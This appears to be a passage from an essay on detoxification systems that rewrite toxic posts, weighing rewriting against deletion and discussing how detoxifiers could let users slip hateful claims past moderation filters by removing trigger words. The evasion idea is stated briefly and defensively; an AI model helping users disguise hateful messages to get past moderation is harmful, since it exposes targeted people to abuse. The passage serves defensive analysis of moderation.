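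Comparing rewriting with deletion is fair for posts that a platform would otherwise remove, but it does not justify rewriting posts that would have stayed up. Rewriting can also wrong the writer by attributing to them something they never said, which deletion cannot do.

*AMEND* raises a similar concern about covert censorship and the loss of legitimate dissent. It argues that human oversight is easier because its system sets a minimum for how much meaning a rewrite must keep and records each decision. The record helps the operator find out why the system chose a rewrite, but writers benefit only if they can see it and challenge the result.

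### Misuse to get past moderation

Shao and colleagues warn that detoxification could help users evade moderation or write harmful messages that look safe, and say they do not endorse such use. El Attar and colleagues say they cannot rule out the reverse risk, that someone might use their work to turn harmless text into toxic text.

These replies are honest but do not protect anyone. A platform that runs the detoxifier itself can do more: it can check the original for hate and threats before offering a rewrite, and refuse to rewrite a post whose claim is hateful. Checking only the rewrite would be a mistake, because the detoxifier has removed the words most filters rely on.

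That does not stop people who detoxify their messages elsewhere before posting them. Withholding detoxifiers would probably make little difference, since ordinary chat models can already rewrite text politely. The better defence is to moderate messages for what they claim and whom they target, as well as for their vocabulary.
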